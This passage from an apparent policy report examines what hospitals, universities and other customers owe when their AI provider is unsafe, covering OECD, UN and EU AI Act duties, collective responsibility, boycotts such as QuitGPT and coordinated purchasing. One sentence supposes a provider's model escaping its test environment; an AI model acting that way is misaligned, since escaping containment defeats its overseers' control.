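In the first row, the hospital causes the harm if the fault is entirely its own, such as loading a leaflet that gives the wrong dose. If a faulty model and poor supervision combine to injure a patient, the hospital and the software firm may both contribute to the harm, and each contributor owes part of the remedy. The remedy could include medical care, compensation, an apology and changes that prevent a repeat.

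The second row is more surprising, because the hospital's fees help to keep the provider in business. But the companion app is not part of the hospital's operations, products or services. It seems right to read "operations" narrowly, so that it excludes paying suppliers. Otherwise every company would be linked to everything that any of its suppliers did, and the grade would be useless for deciding what to work on first.

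The hospital is still "directly linked" to the labellers, whom it has never heard of, because their work went into a product it uses. The OECD applies this grade along the whole chain of companies that make and use AI, so the hospital doesn't need a contract with the labelling firm for the link to count as direct.

Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity would give nearly the opposite result. On their view, the hospital can't have contributed to labelling that ended before it became a customer, but it contributes slightly to what the provider does with the fees the hospital pays. The results differ because the standards concern what goes into a company's products, whereas Lepora and Goodin consider what the company's conduct helps to bring about.

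The two approaches agree that a company that contributes to a harm bears more responsibility than one that is only connected to it, and that what the contributor could have foreseen matters. But a company's motives don't affect its grade. A cloud host that wanted safety sacrificed for longer conversations gets the same grade as one that supplied the same service reluctantly. A company can also be linked to a harm without knowing about it. A hospital that could not have known how the labellers were treated is not to blame for their treatment, but it is still linked to it and has to act once it finds out.

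The standards are practical for managers, who can trace the parts of a product more easily than what a supplier does with its income. But the standards leave out most of what worries critics of AI companies' customers. A hospital could follow them fully and still be complicit, in the philosophers' sense, in what its provider does elsewhere.

### The UN's study of buyers

The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is about states and businesses that buy AI without developing it. A working group of experts wrote it, using written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, campaign groups and academics, as well as interviews and consultations. People who send in submissions usually want to make a complaint or promote a policy, so the report is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

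Its main finding is that many buyers don't know what AI they are using or what it could do to people. Expertise is often scattered across departments, and companies pass responsibility down the supply chain. Spain's national football league, for example, received a fine for allegedly introducing biometric identification at stadiums without first assessing the effect on people's privacy. The league disputed the fine, saying it was not responsible for processing the data. Small firms often buy AI to save money and have nobody who understands how it works. Some businesses now use AI to check their partners for human rights abuses, and the working group warns them that they can't outsource their responsibility. A hospital would be ignoring this warning if it relied on its chatbot to assess the chatbot's own provider.

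Among other things, the working group recommends that businesses:

- list the AI systems they use and assess the effects on human rights before and during use;
- write human rights requirements into their tenders;
- have a body at board level oversee AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare;
- give people who are harmed a way to complain and get a remedy.

It also suggests asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. In high-risk cases, it says the need to explain how an algorithm works should override trade secrets. That would help a hospital whose software firm can't or won't reveal which model is inside the chatbot. Its recommendations for states include a public register of AI systems used by public bodies and companies, and a shift in the burden of proof, so that victims wouldn't have to show how a system they can't inspect caused the harm.

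A public hospital or school comes partly under the report's advice to states, which is stricter in places. People can usually stop dealing with a business whose AI they distrust, but they often can't do without a public service.

The report concentrates on narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. This was already a serious limitation in 2025, when many organisations were buying access to general-purpose models. If a company sells only a hiring tool, an employer can find most of the harm the company does by studying that tool. But a provider of general-purpose models may sell the same model to a hospital and to lonely teenagers, and use the income to build a more powerful one. The report covers little of this because it doesn't directly address how companies develop AI.

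The working group's report discusses deciding not to use AI at all. The group thinks some systems are incompatible with human rights however carefully people use them, such as mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time facial recognition. It wants countries to agree on prohibited uses, and complains that current laws set no absolute limits. That complaint is too strong, because the report itself notes that the EU bans certain systems. But it is fair about the impact assessments that EU law requires, since the law doesn't specify a result that would rule a system out.

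These limits apply to uses rather than to suppliers. In 2022, the Danish data protection authority suspended the use of Google's laptops and software in one town's primary schools because of the risk to the schools' personal data. The working group gives no comparable rule for a school whose product works well but comes from a reckless company.

### The OECD's guidance

The OECD's guidance, which came out on 19 February 2026, covers more of the supply chain. The OECD sorts companies by what they do:

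1. Suppliers of inputs, such as data, computing power and money.
2. Companies that design, build, adapt, release or operate AI systems.
3. Users, including companies outside the technology industry.

The cloud host is in the first group, the provider and the software firm are in the second, and the hospital is in the third. A company can belong to more than one group. For example, if the cloud host also adapts the model for its own clients, it has the duties of the second group too.

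All three groups should follow the same six steps. For the hospital, they might look like this:

| Step | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Build responsible conduct into policies | Put a senior manager in charge of AI risks and plan for failures |
| Identify and assess harms | List every AI system in use and who made it, then look harder at the risky ones |
| Stop, prevent or reduce them | Test the chatbot independently and involve the staff who work with it |
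| Track the results | Check whether promised improvements happened and worked |
| Communicate | Publish the main risks and what it has done about them |
| Provide remedy or help with it | Compensate patients it has harmed, and press suppliers to compensate people they have harmed |

The OECD doesn't expect ordinary users to investigate everything. A company that uses AI only to tidy up its meeting notes may reasonably focus on more serious risks unrelated to AI. If a supplier looks risky, the user should ask which dangers the supplier has found, what it is doing about them and how it will compensate victims. If the answers aren't detailed enough, the user can turn to academic studies, reports by campaign groups and AI safety ratings, but should keep asking the supplier.

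Small firms should do all this too, but in proportion to their size, how they are involved and how severe the harm is. The OECD encourages them to share the cost of investigations through industry groups, and suggests that companies concentrate on "control points", the few businesses that a large part of an industry relies on. One thorough check of a big AI provider could spare thousands of schools from doing their own, poorer checks. But the OECD trusts such checks partly because control points usually face audits or regulation already, so the checks are less reassuring where nobody independent has examined the provider.

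The guidance is voluntary, but countries that follow the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies have national contact points, where anyone can bring a complaint against a company. These offices offer mediation and publish a final statement, but they don't award damages. Complaints are more useful against a provider or a cloud host than against a local hospital, because the guidelines were written for multinationals.

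OECD Watch, which represents campaign groups at the OECD, counts hospitals and universities among the users the guidance covers. It welcomed the six steps but found three gaps. The guidance doesn't describe, with examples, the wide range of harms AI can do. It doesn't single out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. And it only hints at the weaknesses of other standards and laws, particularly on remedy and on consulting the people affected. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports a similar complaint from a trade union body, which regretted the lack of recommendations on specific risks to workers.

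The OECD deliberately left a full list of harms out of its guidance so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. That is a reasonable aim, and the guidance does list a few high-risk uses, including mental health advice and companionship for minors. But a large bank can work out its own list of dangers more easily than a village school can. OECD Watch expects the OECD to publish examples online for particular risks and kinds of user, which would help if they include schools and hospitals.

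### The EU AI Act

Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's AI Act is binding. Most of its duties for deployers, such as the hospital, are in Article 26, which applies only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
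- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using it in the workplace.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU database, and must not use it if it isn't. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* adds that public bodies and some private ones must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and notify the authorities.

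Deployers must suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the provider or distributor, and the national authority that supervises the market, without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

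The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the rest of this report does, to mean whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. A hospital would therefore normally report a problem to the software firm that sold it the chatbot. The company that trained the model might hear about the problem only if the software firm passed it on.

The duty to suspend has no exception for patients who rely on the system. If a hospital learns that its chatbot may be dangerous, it must switch the chatbot off, even if no nurse is free to answer the phone. A hospital without a fallback might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without advice.

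None of these duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter most to customers are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 changes relaxed |
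| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Deployers' duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Deployers' duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

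The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of the listed uses, and medical devices as an example of the products. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that the 2027 and 2028 dates apply to deployers' duties.

A chatbot for patients could fall into either group or neither. If it only books appointments, it is probably not high-risk, because the new rules don't count AI used solely for convenience or efficiency as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A chatbot that advises people with chest pain might count as high-risk, either because it is part of a medical device or because it sorts emergency patients, which is one of the listed uses.

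Private deployers may have even longer to comply. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the seller can keep supplying the same version to new customers. Replacing the model inside a chatbot should presumably count as a significant change, since the model generates all the answers, but the regulation doesn't settle this.

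The 2026 changes should also help software firms that can't answer their customers' questions. Under the Act, a firm that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original supplier must then tell the firm about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail. But the original supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Hospitals should ask whether their software firm's supplier has done so, because building a chatbot against the supplier's terms is itself a bad sign.

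The new ban on intimate images shows most clearly how the EU treats customers of unsafe providers. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards, but a customer breaks it only by using the system to make them. The regulation specifically allows people to use such a system for lawful purposes, even if the provider failed to install the required safeguards. A travel agency could therefore legally illustrate its brochures with an image generator that other people were using to create nude images of strangers, though the legality of this use doesn't answer the moral objection that the agency's money supports the provider.

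### A risk to everyone

The UN's report, the OECD's guidance and the AI Act mostly address harm to particular people, such as a worker under surveillance or a patient who gets bad advice. Those people can complain, take part in consultations and receive compensation, which nobody could do if an AI system killed everyone.

The parts of the OECD's guidance about prevention fit the risk of human extinction from AI quite well. They cover potential harms as well as actual ones. Under the guidance, companies should judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three counts. Companies should also monitor unlikely but very severe risks as well as likely but milder ones, so they can't ignore a catastrophe just because it is improbable.

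The guidance is less helpful on which risk to deal with first. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its next model will kill all eight billion people on Earth, and expects its current chatbot to contribute to 50 deaths. The next model's expected death toll is far higher, at 800,000. But the OECD gives no formula for combining likelihood with severity and leaves each company to decide which risk is most significant, so a provider could put the chatbot first and still claim to have followed the guidance.

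Remedy fits worst, but it still has some use because the OECD's list of remedies goes beyond compensation to include guarantees that the harm won't happen again, which can mean shutting a system down. People could reasonably demand such a guarantee if a provider's model escaped its test environment, even if it did no damage.

The grades of involvement also fit customers poorly. They sensibly cover the companies that supply a provider with computers and capital, since those companies can do the most to slow dangerous research, but they mostly miss the customers whose fees help pay for it. Anthropic's small customers together supply about a quarter of its revenue, yet under a standard applied to one company at a time, each could truthfully call its contribution trivial.

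## What many customers owe together

Each of Anthropic's roughly 40 million small customers can call their own payments trivial, but the company could hardly ignore them if they all left or all demanded the same safeguard. That combined influence is a reason to hold them responsible as a group, but it is hard to do so when they have never met, most of them don't know who the others are, and nobody can decide anything on their behalf.

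### Blame for failing to organise

Virginia Held asked in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) whether strangers could share blame for something none of them could have prevented alone. In one of her examples, passengers in a subway car watch one man attack another. Several of them together could easily stop him, and they obviously should, but nobody acts. Held thinks the passengers are to blame as a collection.

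In another example, a building collapses and traps a man. Three passers-by could free him if they worked together, but they can't agree on how to do it, and he dies. Held thinks they can be blamed for not organizing themselves into a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to use the right method, since it wasn't obvious.

AI customers are more like the passers-by. Even if they all agreed that their provider was endangering suicidal users, some would want to leave, some an independent audit, and others a new law. On Held's view, they might be to blame for never setting up a way to choose among these options.

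One objection is that an unorganised collection isn't an agent. It can't weigh reasons or make decisions, so it fails List's conditions for responsibility, and it seems odd to blame it for not deciding when it had no means of deciding. Held can answer that the blame falls on the members, which she thinks is how an unorganised collection differs from a corporation. But then someone has to explain what each member did wrong, and a passer-by who begged the other two to agree on a plan and was ignored seems to have done nothing wrong.

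Stephanie Collins avoids this problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013). On her account, the strangers have no duty as a group until they form one, but each has an individual duty to take steps towards forming it. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Moral Duties* (2014), thinks that people can hold a duty jointly even without a group agent, so each should start by asking what they could do together.

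Collins's version is more useful to a hospital because the hospital can act on it alone. The hospital can ask its hospital association to put AI providers' safety on the agenda, offer a staff member to help, and say what it would be willing to sign. If the other hospitals aren't interested, it has still done its part.

Forty million customers can't talk to each other the way Held's passers-by could. The duty to organise is therefore strongest for customers that already belong to a group, such as a hospital association or a university consortium. Somebody with a $20 subscription may owe little more than signing on to a sensible campaign.

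### Responsibility without guilt

Iris Marion Young argued most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people help to maintain injustices even when they have good individual excuses. One of her main examples was the sweatshop. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners all follow ordinary commercial rules, and together they maintain a system that leaves workers exposed to abuse. Young thought that taking part in such a system gives people a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. In her view, most of them aren't guilty of anything and don't owe compensation, though a factory owner who locks the fire exits is still guilty in the usual way.

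Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* that responsibility can't stay forward-looking forever. If a hospital ought to help organise other customers in 2026 and has done nothing by 2028, it has neglected a duty, and people can blame it for that. Nussbaum seems right. Young worried that blame makes people defensive, which is a good reason to start by inviting customers to help, but it doesn't show that those who ignore the invitation for years are blameless.

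Garrath Williams takes a similar view of climate change in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*. He sees many accomplices there but no clear principal, and he doesn't think the charge against them is "one of guilt, exactly". He also warns that admitting complicity can turn into hand-wringing unless people are determined to take part in change. AI customers have an easier task than motorists because they can identify the principal, which is the provider. They can blame it for its conduct and still accept that they need to do some organising themselves.

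Young suggested four guides to how much each participant should do. Power is influence over the system, and privilege is how much someone gains from it. Interest is how much someone stands to gain from changing it, and collective ability is how easily someone can act through groups that already exist. For the hospital, an integrator that supplies several percent of a provider's revenue, and a national government that buys AI for its agencies, the guides come out roughly like this:

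| | Hospital | Large integrator | Government buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Low | High with its own provider | Highest, since it can also make laws |
| Privilege | Moderate | Highest, since its business depends on the model | Moderate |
| Interest | High, because its patients and staff share the risks | Mixed, because stricter safeguards could slow its product | Highest, because all its citizens share the risks |
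| Collective ability | High, through hospital associations | Low, because its natural allies are its competitors | High, through shared contracts and treaties |

The government should do the most. The integrator comes next because it has much more power than the hospital, although the hospital could find allies more easily. The guides contain no rule for weighing power against the ability to act with others, and someone who weighed them differently could put the hospital second.

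A powerful buyer can also pressure a provider to drop safeguards. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. This coordinated departure by an enormous customer punished a provider for keeping a restriction. Whether customers should act together therefore depends on what they plan to ask for.

### QuitGPT

The largest attempt to organise AI customers in 2026 was QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to leave ChatGPT. It began after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc, a political fund that supports Trump. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman also complained that the US immigration agency ICE had used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had helped launch a $125 million lobbying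 effort against state regulation of AI and had signed a deal with the Pentagon the same night Anthropic lost its place there.

The campaign's demands changed over time. On an early version of its website, QuitGPT promised to stop once OpenAI's executives committed to ending donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organisers also wanted OpenAI to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

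The campaign's demands have little to do with suicidal users or escaped research models. OpenAI could meet all of them without changing any safeguard in its consumer chatbot. A hospital worried about those safeguards could still join, but the campaign might succeed and end before anyone had addressed the hospital's concern.

The campaign claimed 700,000 supporters early on, as Futurism reported, and the organisers later told Psst.org that they had reached four and a half million. According to a footnote on the QuitGPT website, the total counts people who shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site. By June the site claimed four million, based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. These totals don't measure how many people left ChatGPT, since someone who shared a post and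 kept paying for it would count.

The number of cancellations is even less certain. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* cites the website for a figure of 1.5 million people cancelling paid subscriptions, but the organisers later estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, less than 0.4% of the $13.1 billion OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, about 31 times the yearly value of the lost subscriptions. Nobody could have observed such a fall, because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded.

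Independent data show that customers reacted sharply to OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War, but the reaction mostly didn't last. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On 28 February, the day after the deal, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. The number using it fell by 13% that day and 5% the next, but after both falls it was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Later in March, TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) used card data from about 28 million American consumers and found that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers rapidly. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May.

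It is hard to tell how many cancellations the campaign caused. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the main AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. More than half of ChatGPT's subscribers would probably have left within a year without any boycott. ChatGPT's market share had also been falling before the Pentagon deal. Bregman himself cited a drop from 69% to 45% in a year as evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable.

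Many of those who left seem to have gone to Claude. Its app reached the top of Apple's US chart on 28 February, and its number of paying consumers grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Claude's rise can't all be attributed to QuitGPT, because Anthropic had also run popular Super Bowl advertisements and released new tools. Anthropic still had far fewer paying consumers than OpenAI in April, when Egan and colleagues found that 0.5% of American consumers were paying Anthropic and 2.4% were paying OpenAI.

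Some institutions moved in the same direction. Over the summer, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences gave its members access to Claude and made the university version of ChatGPT available only on request. One student told The Harvard Crimson that the Pentagon dispute was the only reason he preferred Claude (*Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects*, 2026), but the faculty may have had other reasons. At the University of Edinburgh, one campaigner collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing more than 4,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month.

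OpenAI added new language against domestic surveillance, which met part of one demand. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". Employees, journalists and users were all complaining at once, so nobody can tell how much the boycott contributed. In June the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT, so its organisers evidently weren't satisfied.

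### One provider or all of them

*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 9 September 2026) calls for a boycott of the whole technology. Marcus argues that the leading companies are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent, and that neither they nor the US government has a serious plan for the risks. He worries about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity.

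Marcus wants companies to pause building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust, and would lift the boycott once they "get their house in order". He doesn't object to older forms of AI that follow fixed rules, such as route planners, because none of them has unexpectedly hacked a website. He replies to the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China. He calls a boycott a last resort and would prefer government action, but he doubts that the government will act.

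The two boycotts require very different sacrifices. Bregman thinks successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and ChatGPT is easy to give up because its competitors are so similar. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat the main services as substitutes, which supports him. Even Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign against a long list of technology companies, recommends QuitGPT to people who want to take only one action. Marcus's boycott, however, leaves people with no similar product to switch to. A hospital that joined it could have to close a night-time advice service that prevents serious injuries.

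But the easy boycott may achieve less if it succeeds, because the next provider gets the money. The industry might even end up with more if customers switch from ChatGPT to Claude. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paying users spent an average of $63 in March and OpenAI's spent $22, though most new Claude subscribers took the $20 plan. Switching therefore defeats the purpose for someone who objects to the race to build more powerful systems, but not for someone who objects only to the Pentagon deal.

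The choice of target also affects what a provider can do to end the boycott. Brockman could stop making political donations immediately, and other executives would know why. Under Marcus's boycott, a company that became much safer on its own would gain nothing if customers stayed away until the whole industry improved. He also thinks companies may have to stop using large language models as their core technology, which would mean giving up most of what they sell.

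A boycott would work better if customers applied one standard to all providers and lifted the boycott for each one that met it. They could then start by boycotting the whole industry, and the first company to comply would win their business. This would work well for conditions that a single company can meet, such as independent testing of its consumer products, but badly for Marcus's larger aim of a pause. A pause needs an agreement between competitors or between governments, and a boycott can at most push them towards one.

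### How often boycotts work

Older research suggests that about a quarter of boycotts achieve at least part of what their organizers ask for. Monroe Friedman examined 90 American boycotts for *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985) and judged 24 of them, or 27%, at least partly successful. Brayden King, who studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, has estimated that roughly a quarter of those that received national news coverage led to concessions.

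These rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because many fail before they get any newspaper coverage. They also don't show how many of the companies would have changed anyway. On the other hand, they leave out companies that gave in quietly to avoid a boycott.

King found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) that companies conceded more often when a boycott received a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation had already declined. Lost sales from the boycott itself seem to matter less than campaigners expect. Consistent with this, OpenAI promised in March to amend an unpopular contract even though the number of people using ChatGPT had barely fallen.

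Online anger is a poor guide to sales. In 2020, people called for a boycott of Goya, an American food company, after its chief executive praised Trump. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, then returned to normal within three weeks. The same researchers found that Bud Light's sales fell by about 28% in the three months after conservatives began boycotting the beer in 2023. Its drinkers could switch to many other light beers, much as ChatGPT's users can switch to other chatbots.

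Bregman includes Bud Light among his successes, along with the campaign against Nestlé's marketing of baby formula and the Montgomery bus boycott. The last two required sustained effort. The Nestlé boycott ran from 1977 to 1984, when the company agreed to follow an international marketing code, and campaigners resumed it in 1988 because they thought Nestlé had broken its word. Black residents of Montgomery avoided the buses for 381 days and badly hurt the bus company, but the buses were desegregated only after the Supreme Court upheld a federal court ruling. The boycott and the lawsuit supported each other, which suggests that AI customers should press for laws as well as leave unsafe providers.

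Nearly all of this research is about shoppers. Hospitals and universities are slower to switch providers, but they spend more, sign contracts and can specify in writing what would make them stay.

### Buying on shared conditions

De Fine Licht doubts that a single university's choices make much difference and suggests that universities coordinate. They could keep using AI but buy only from providers that accept a few shared conditions, such as prompt notice of serious incidents and independent tests of the safeguards for vulnerable users. The conditions should cover the provider's consumer products as well as the version that universities buy. Otherwise the provider could protect students and leave everyone else as exposed as before.

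About 200 German universities and research institutes let their contracts with the scientific publisher Elsevier lapse while they negotiated together for better terms, and they reached a national agreement in 2023 after years of talks. They could hold out partly because researchers had other ways to get articles. A group of universities with no alternative to its AI provider would find it much harder to hold out.

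After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, more than 200 clothing brands eventually signed a binding agreement to have their suppliers' factories inspected and to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Inspectors could see whether a factory had a fire door. AI customers would need conditions that outsiders can check just as easily, rather than a general requirement that providers take safety seriously.

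Two thousand hospitals that each paid Anthropic $1 million a year would together spend nearly as much as one of its five largest customers. A provider might negotiate its consumer safeguards with all of those hospitals together, though it would not do so with any one of them.

The first obstacle is free riding. Suppose a provider will accept independent testing only if at least 200 hospitals refuse to renew without it, and refusing costs each hospital $30,000 in staff time and preparation. A hospital wastes that money if only 50 others refuse, and if 300 others refuse, it could benefit from the tests without spending anything. Its refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 199 others refuse, so a hospital that considers only its budget will leave refusing to others.

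A conditional pledge removes part of this problem. Each hospital promises to refuse, but the promise binds nobody until 200 have signed, so no hospital has to refuse with too few others to make a difference. Some will still hope that others sign first. The organisers can reduce that temptation by sharing the detailed test results only with signatories, although they should make any urgent danger public. A hospital that accepts Collins's duty to help form a group has little excuse for not signing, because the pledge binds it only if enough others sign to make the refusal likely to work.

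The second obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. United States law protects protest more than commercial pressure. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers who refused to take court-appointed cases until the government paid them more. Hospitals that demand protection for other people's teenagers have aims more like those of the Mississippi residents, but they are also businesses that compete with each other. If they also agreed on prices when they met to coordinate these demands, their case would be much closer to the lawyers'.

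Some universities set a helpful precedent when they planned to require companies that make clothes with their logos to use factories with decent pay and free trade unions. The US Justice Department reviewed the plan in 2011 and said it didn't intend to challenge it. In the European Union, the Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to raise competition concerns if the buyers together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. A group of hospitals buying AI would easily stay under the first limit, but might exceed the second if it included every hospital in a city.

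Large integrators face more legal risk, because a few of them could account for much of a provider's sales and they often compete for the same clients. It would be safer for them to ask an independent body to publish a standard, and then decide separately whether to require it. No company could be certain that the others would follow, but each could announce its decision publicly, and a provider that received the same request from several of its largest customers would probably act on it.

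## Pressing for change, leaving, and duties after leaving

A customer that asks its provider for better safeguards, alone or with others, may get a vague reply or none. It then has to decide whether to keep asking or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called the first response voice and the second exit.

Leaving is simple, but the seller may never learn what was wrong. Pressing for change gives the seller more information, but it takes effort and the seller can ignore it. Hirschman, who called these options exit and voice, noticed that easy exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had already switched to trucks, so the railways lost their sharpest critics, and public money made up for the lost revenue. An AI provider with plenty of investors'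 money could end up in a similar position. If the twenty most safety-conscious hospitals leave, it loses very little income and stops hearing from the customers most likely to notice a problem.

Voice also depends on exit, though, since a manager has less reason to listen to a diner who is certain to come back.

### Shareholders who vote and customers who complain

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two strategies in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their mathematical model, a company can keep doing harm or pay to stop. Some investors and consumers are socially responsible, so they give other people's welfare a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. The rest are selfish. Exit means selling the company's shares or boycotting its products, and the company reforms only if doing so raises its value. Voice means a shareholder vote, which the company obeys.

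A simplified version shows why the two work so differently. Suppose reform costs the company C and spares outsiders harm worth B. A responsible shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company, and whose vote would decide the matter, votes for reform if:

**λ(B − (1 − s)C) > sC**

The left side is the net gain to everyone else, weighted by how much the shareholder cares about them. The right side is the shareholder's own loss. If s is tiny, so is that loss, and the shareholder votes for reform whenever B is greater than C, even if λ is small. A customer who leaves has to pay the whole cost of leaving, c. If leaving prevents harm worth b, the customer leaves only if:

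**λb > c**

Suppose λ is 0.1, so that people give gains and losses to others a tenth of the weight they give their own. If a safeguard costs the company $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm, someone with a millionth of the shares would lose $100. They would value the net gain to others, about $200 million, at about $20 million, so they would vote for the safeguard. A hospital that would have to spend $50,000 to leave its provider, and would prevent $200,000 of harm by leaving, counts that harm as only $20,000. It therefore stays, even though leaving would prevent more harm than it costs.

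The economists concluded that if most investors are even slightly responsible and own small stakes in many companies, voice produces the best outcome for society and exit generally doesn't. One reason is that selfish people buy some of the shares and products that responsible people give up. If most investors are selfish, the vote fails and exit does more than voice, though usually still not enough.

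This result doesn't apply well to customers, because a hospital that writes to its provider can only make a request. It applies better to part-owners of a provider, such as Amazon and Google in Anthropic's case, or a university whose endowment buys shares. Even then, the shares must carry real voting power and the voters must agree on what is harmful. A responsible majority that believed the careful developers' defence could vote to speed up dangerous research. The more useful lesson for ordinary customers is that they will leave less often than they should if each bears the full burden of leaving but gives only partial weight to the benefit, which is another reason to keep it easy to leave.

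### When the standards say to leave

Under Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has leverage over a harmful business partner should use it. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, perhaps by offering the partner help or joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after assessing how doing so could harm people's rights.

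The advice changes if the supplier is crucial, meaning that its product is essential to the business and has no reasonable alternative source. The four combinations come out roughly like this:

| | Crucial supplier | Any other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has leverage | Press for change and keep pressing | Press for change, and consider leaving if that fails |
| The customer has little leverage | Try to gain some. If that fails, consider leaving, or stay and be able to show what it has tried | Try to gain some, and consider leaving if that fails |

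The worse the harm, the sooner the customer needs to see improvement. A customer that stays, even with a crucial supplier, must accept any financial, reputational or legal consequences.

The OECD also treats leaving as a last resort, for when pressure has failed or has no realistic prospect of working, or when the harm is too severe. It suggests raising the problem with the supplier's managers or board, writing expectations into contracts, and making future orders depend on the supplier's conduct. A customer can also ask regulators to act, warn that it may leave, or suspend the relationship while the supplier fixes the problem. If it can't leave, it should keep monitoring the supplier and revisit the decision when circumstances change, and it may want to explain publicly why it stayed.

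According to the OECD, customers may find it difficult or impossible to disengage from developers of general-purpose AI because there are so few of them. This difficulty applies mainly to giving up all of these developers at once, rather than switching from one to a competitor. A provider is rarely crucial in the UN's sense unless the customer has made itself dependent on it.

Strictly speaking, these rules cover only harm to which a customer is linked, and the standards probably don't link a hospital to its provider's companion app. The rules are still a sensible guide, but their presumption against leaving should be weaker for customers of AI providers. When a clothing brand abandons a bad factory, the workers it was worried about may lose their jobs, which is a strong reason to try everything else first. But a teenager endangered by a companion app gains nothing from the hospital's contract.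 For customers of AI providers, the main remaining reason against leaving is the possible harm to people who use the customer's own service.

### From a letter to a replacement

Suppose the provider that removed its safeguards for suicidal users has admitted it and done little since. The hospital's plan might look like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Send written demands and start looking for a replacement |
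| Week 4 | Deadline for a written reply |
| Week 5 | If the reply is inadequate, stop nonessential uses and start no new ones |
| Week 12 | Deadline for the repair. If the provider misses it, suspend everything patients can do without and give notice |
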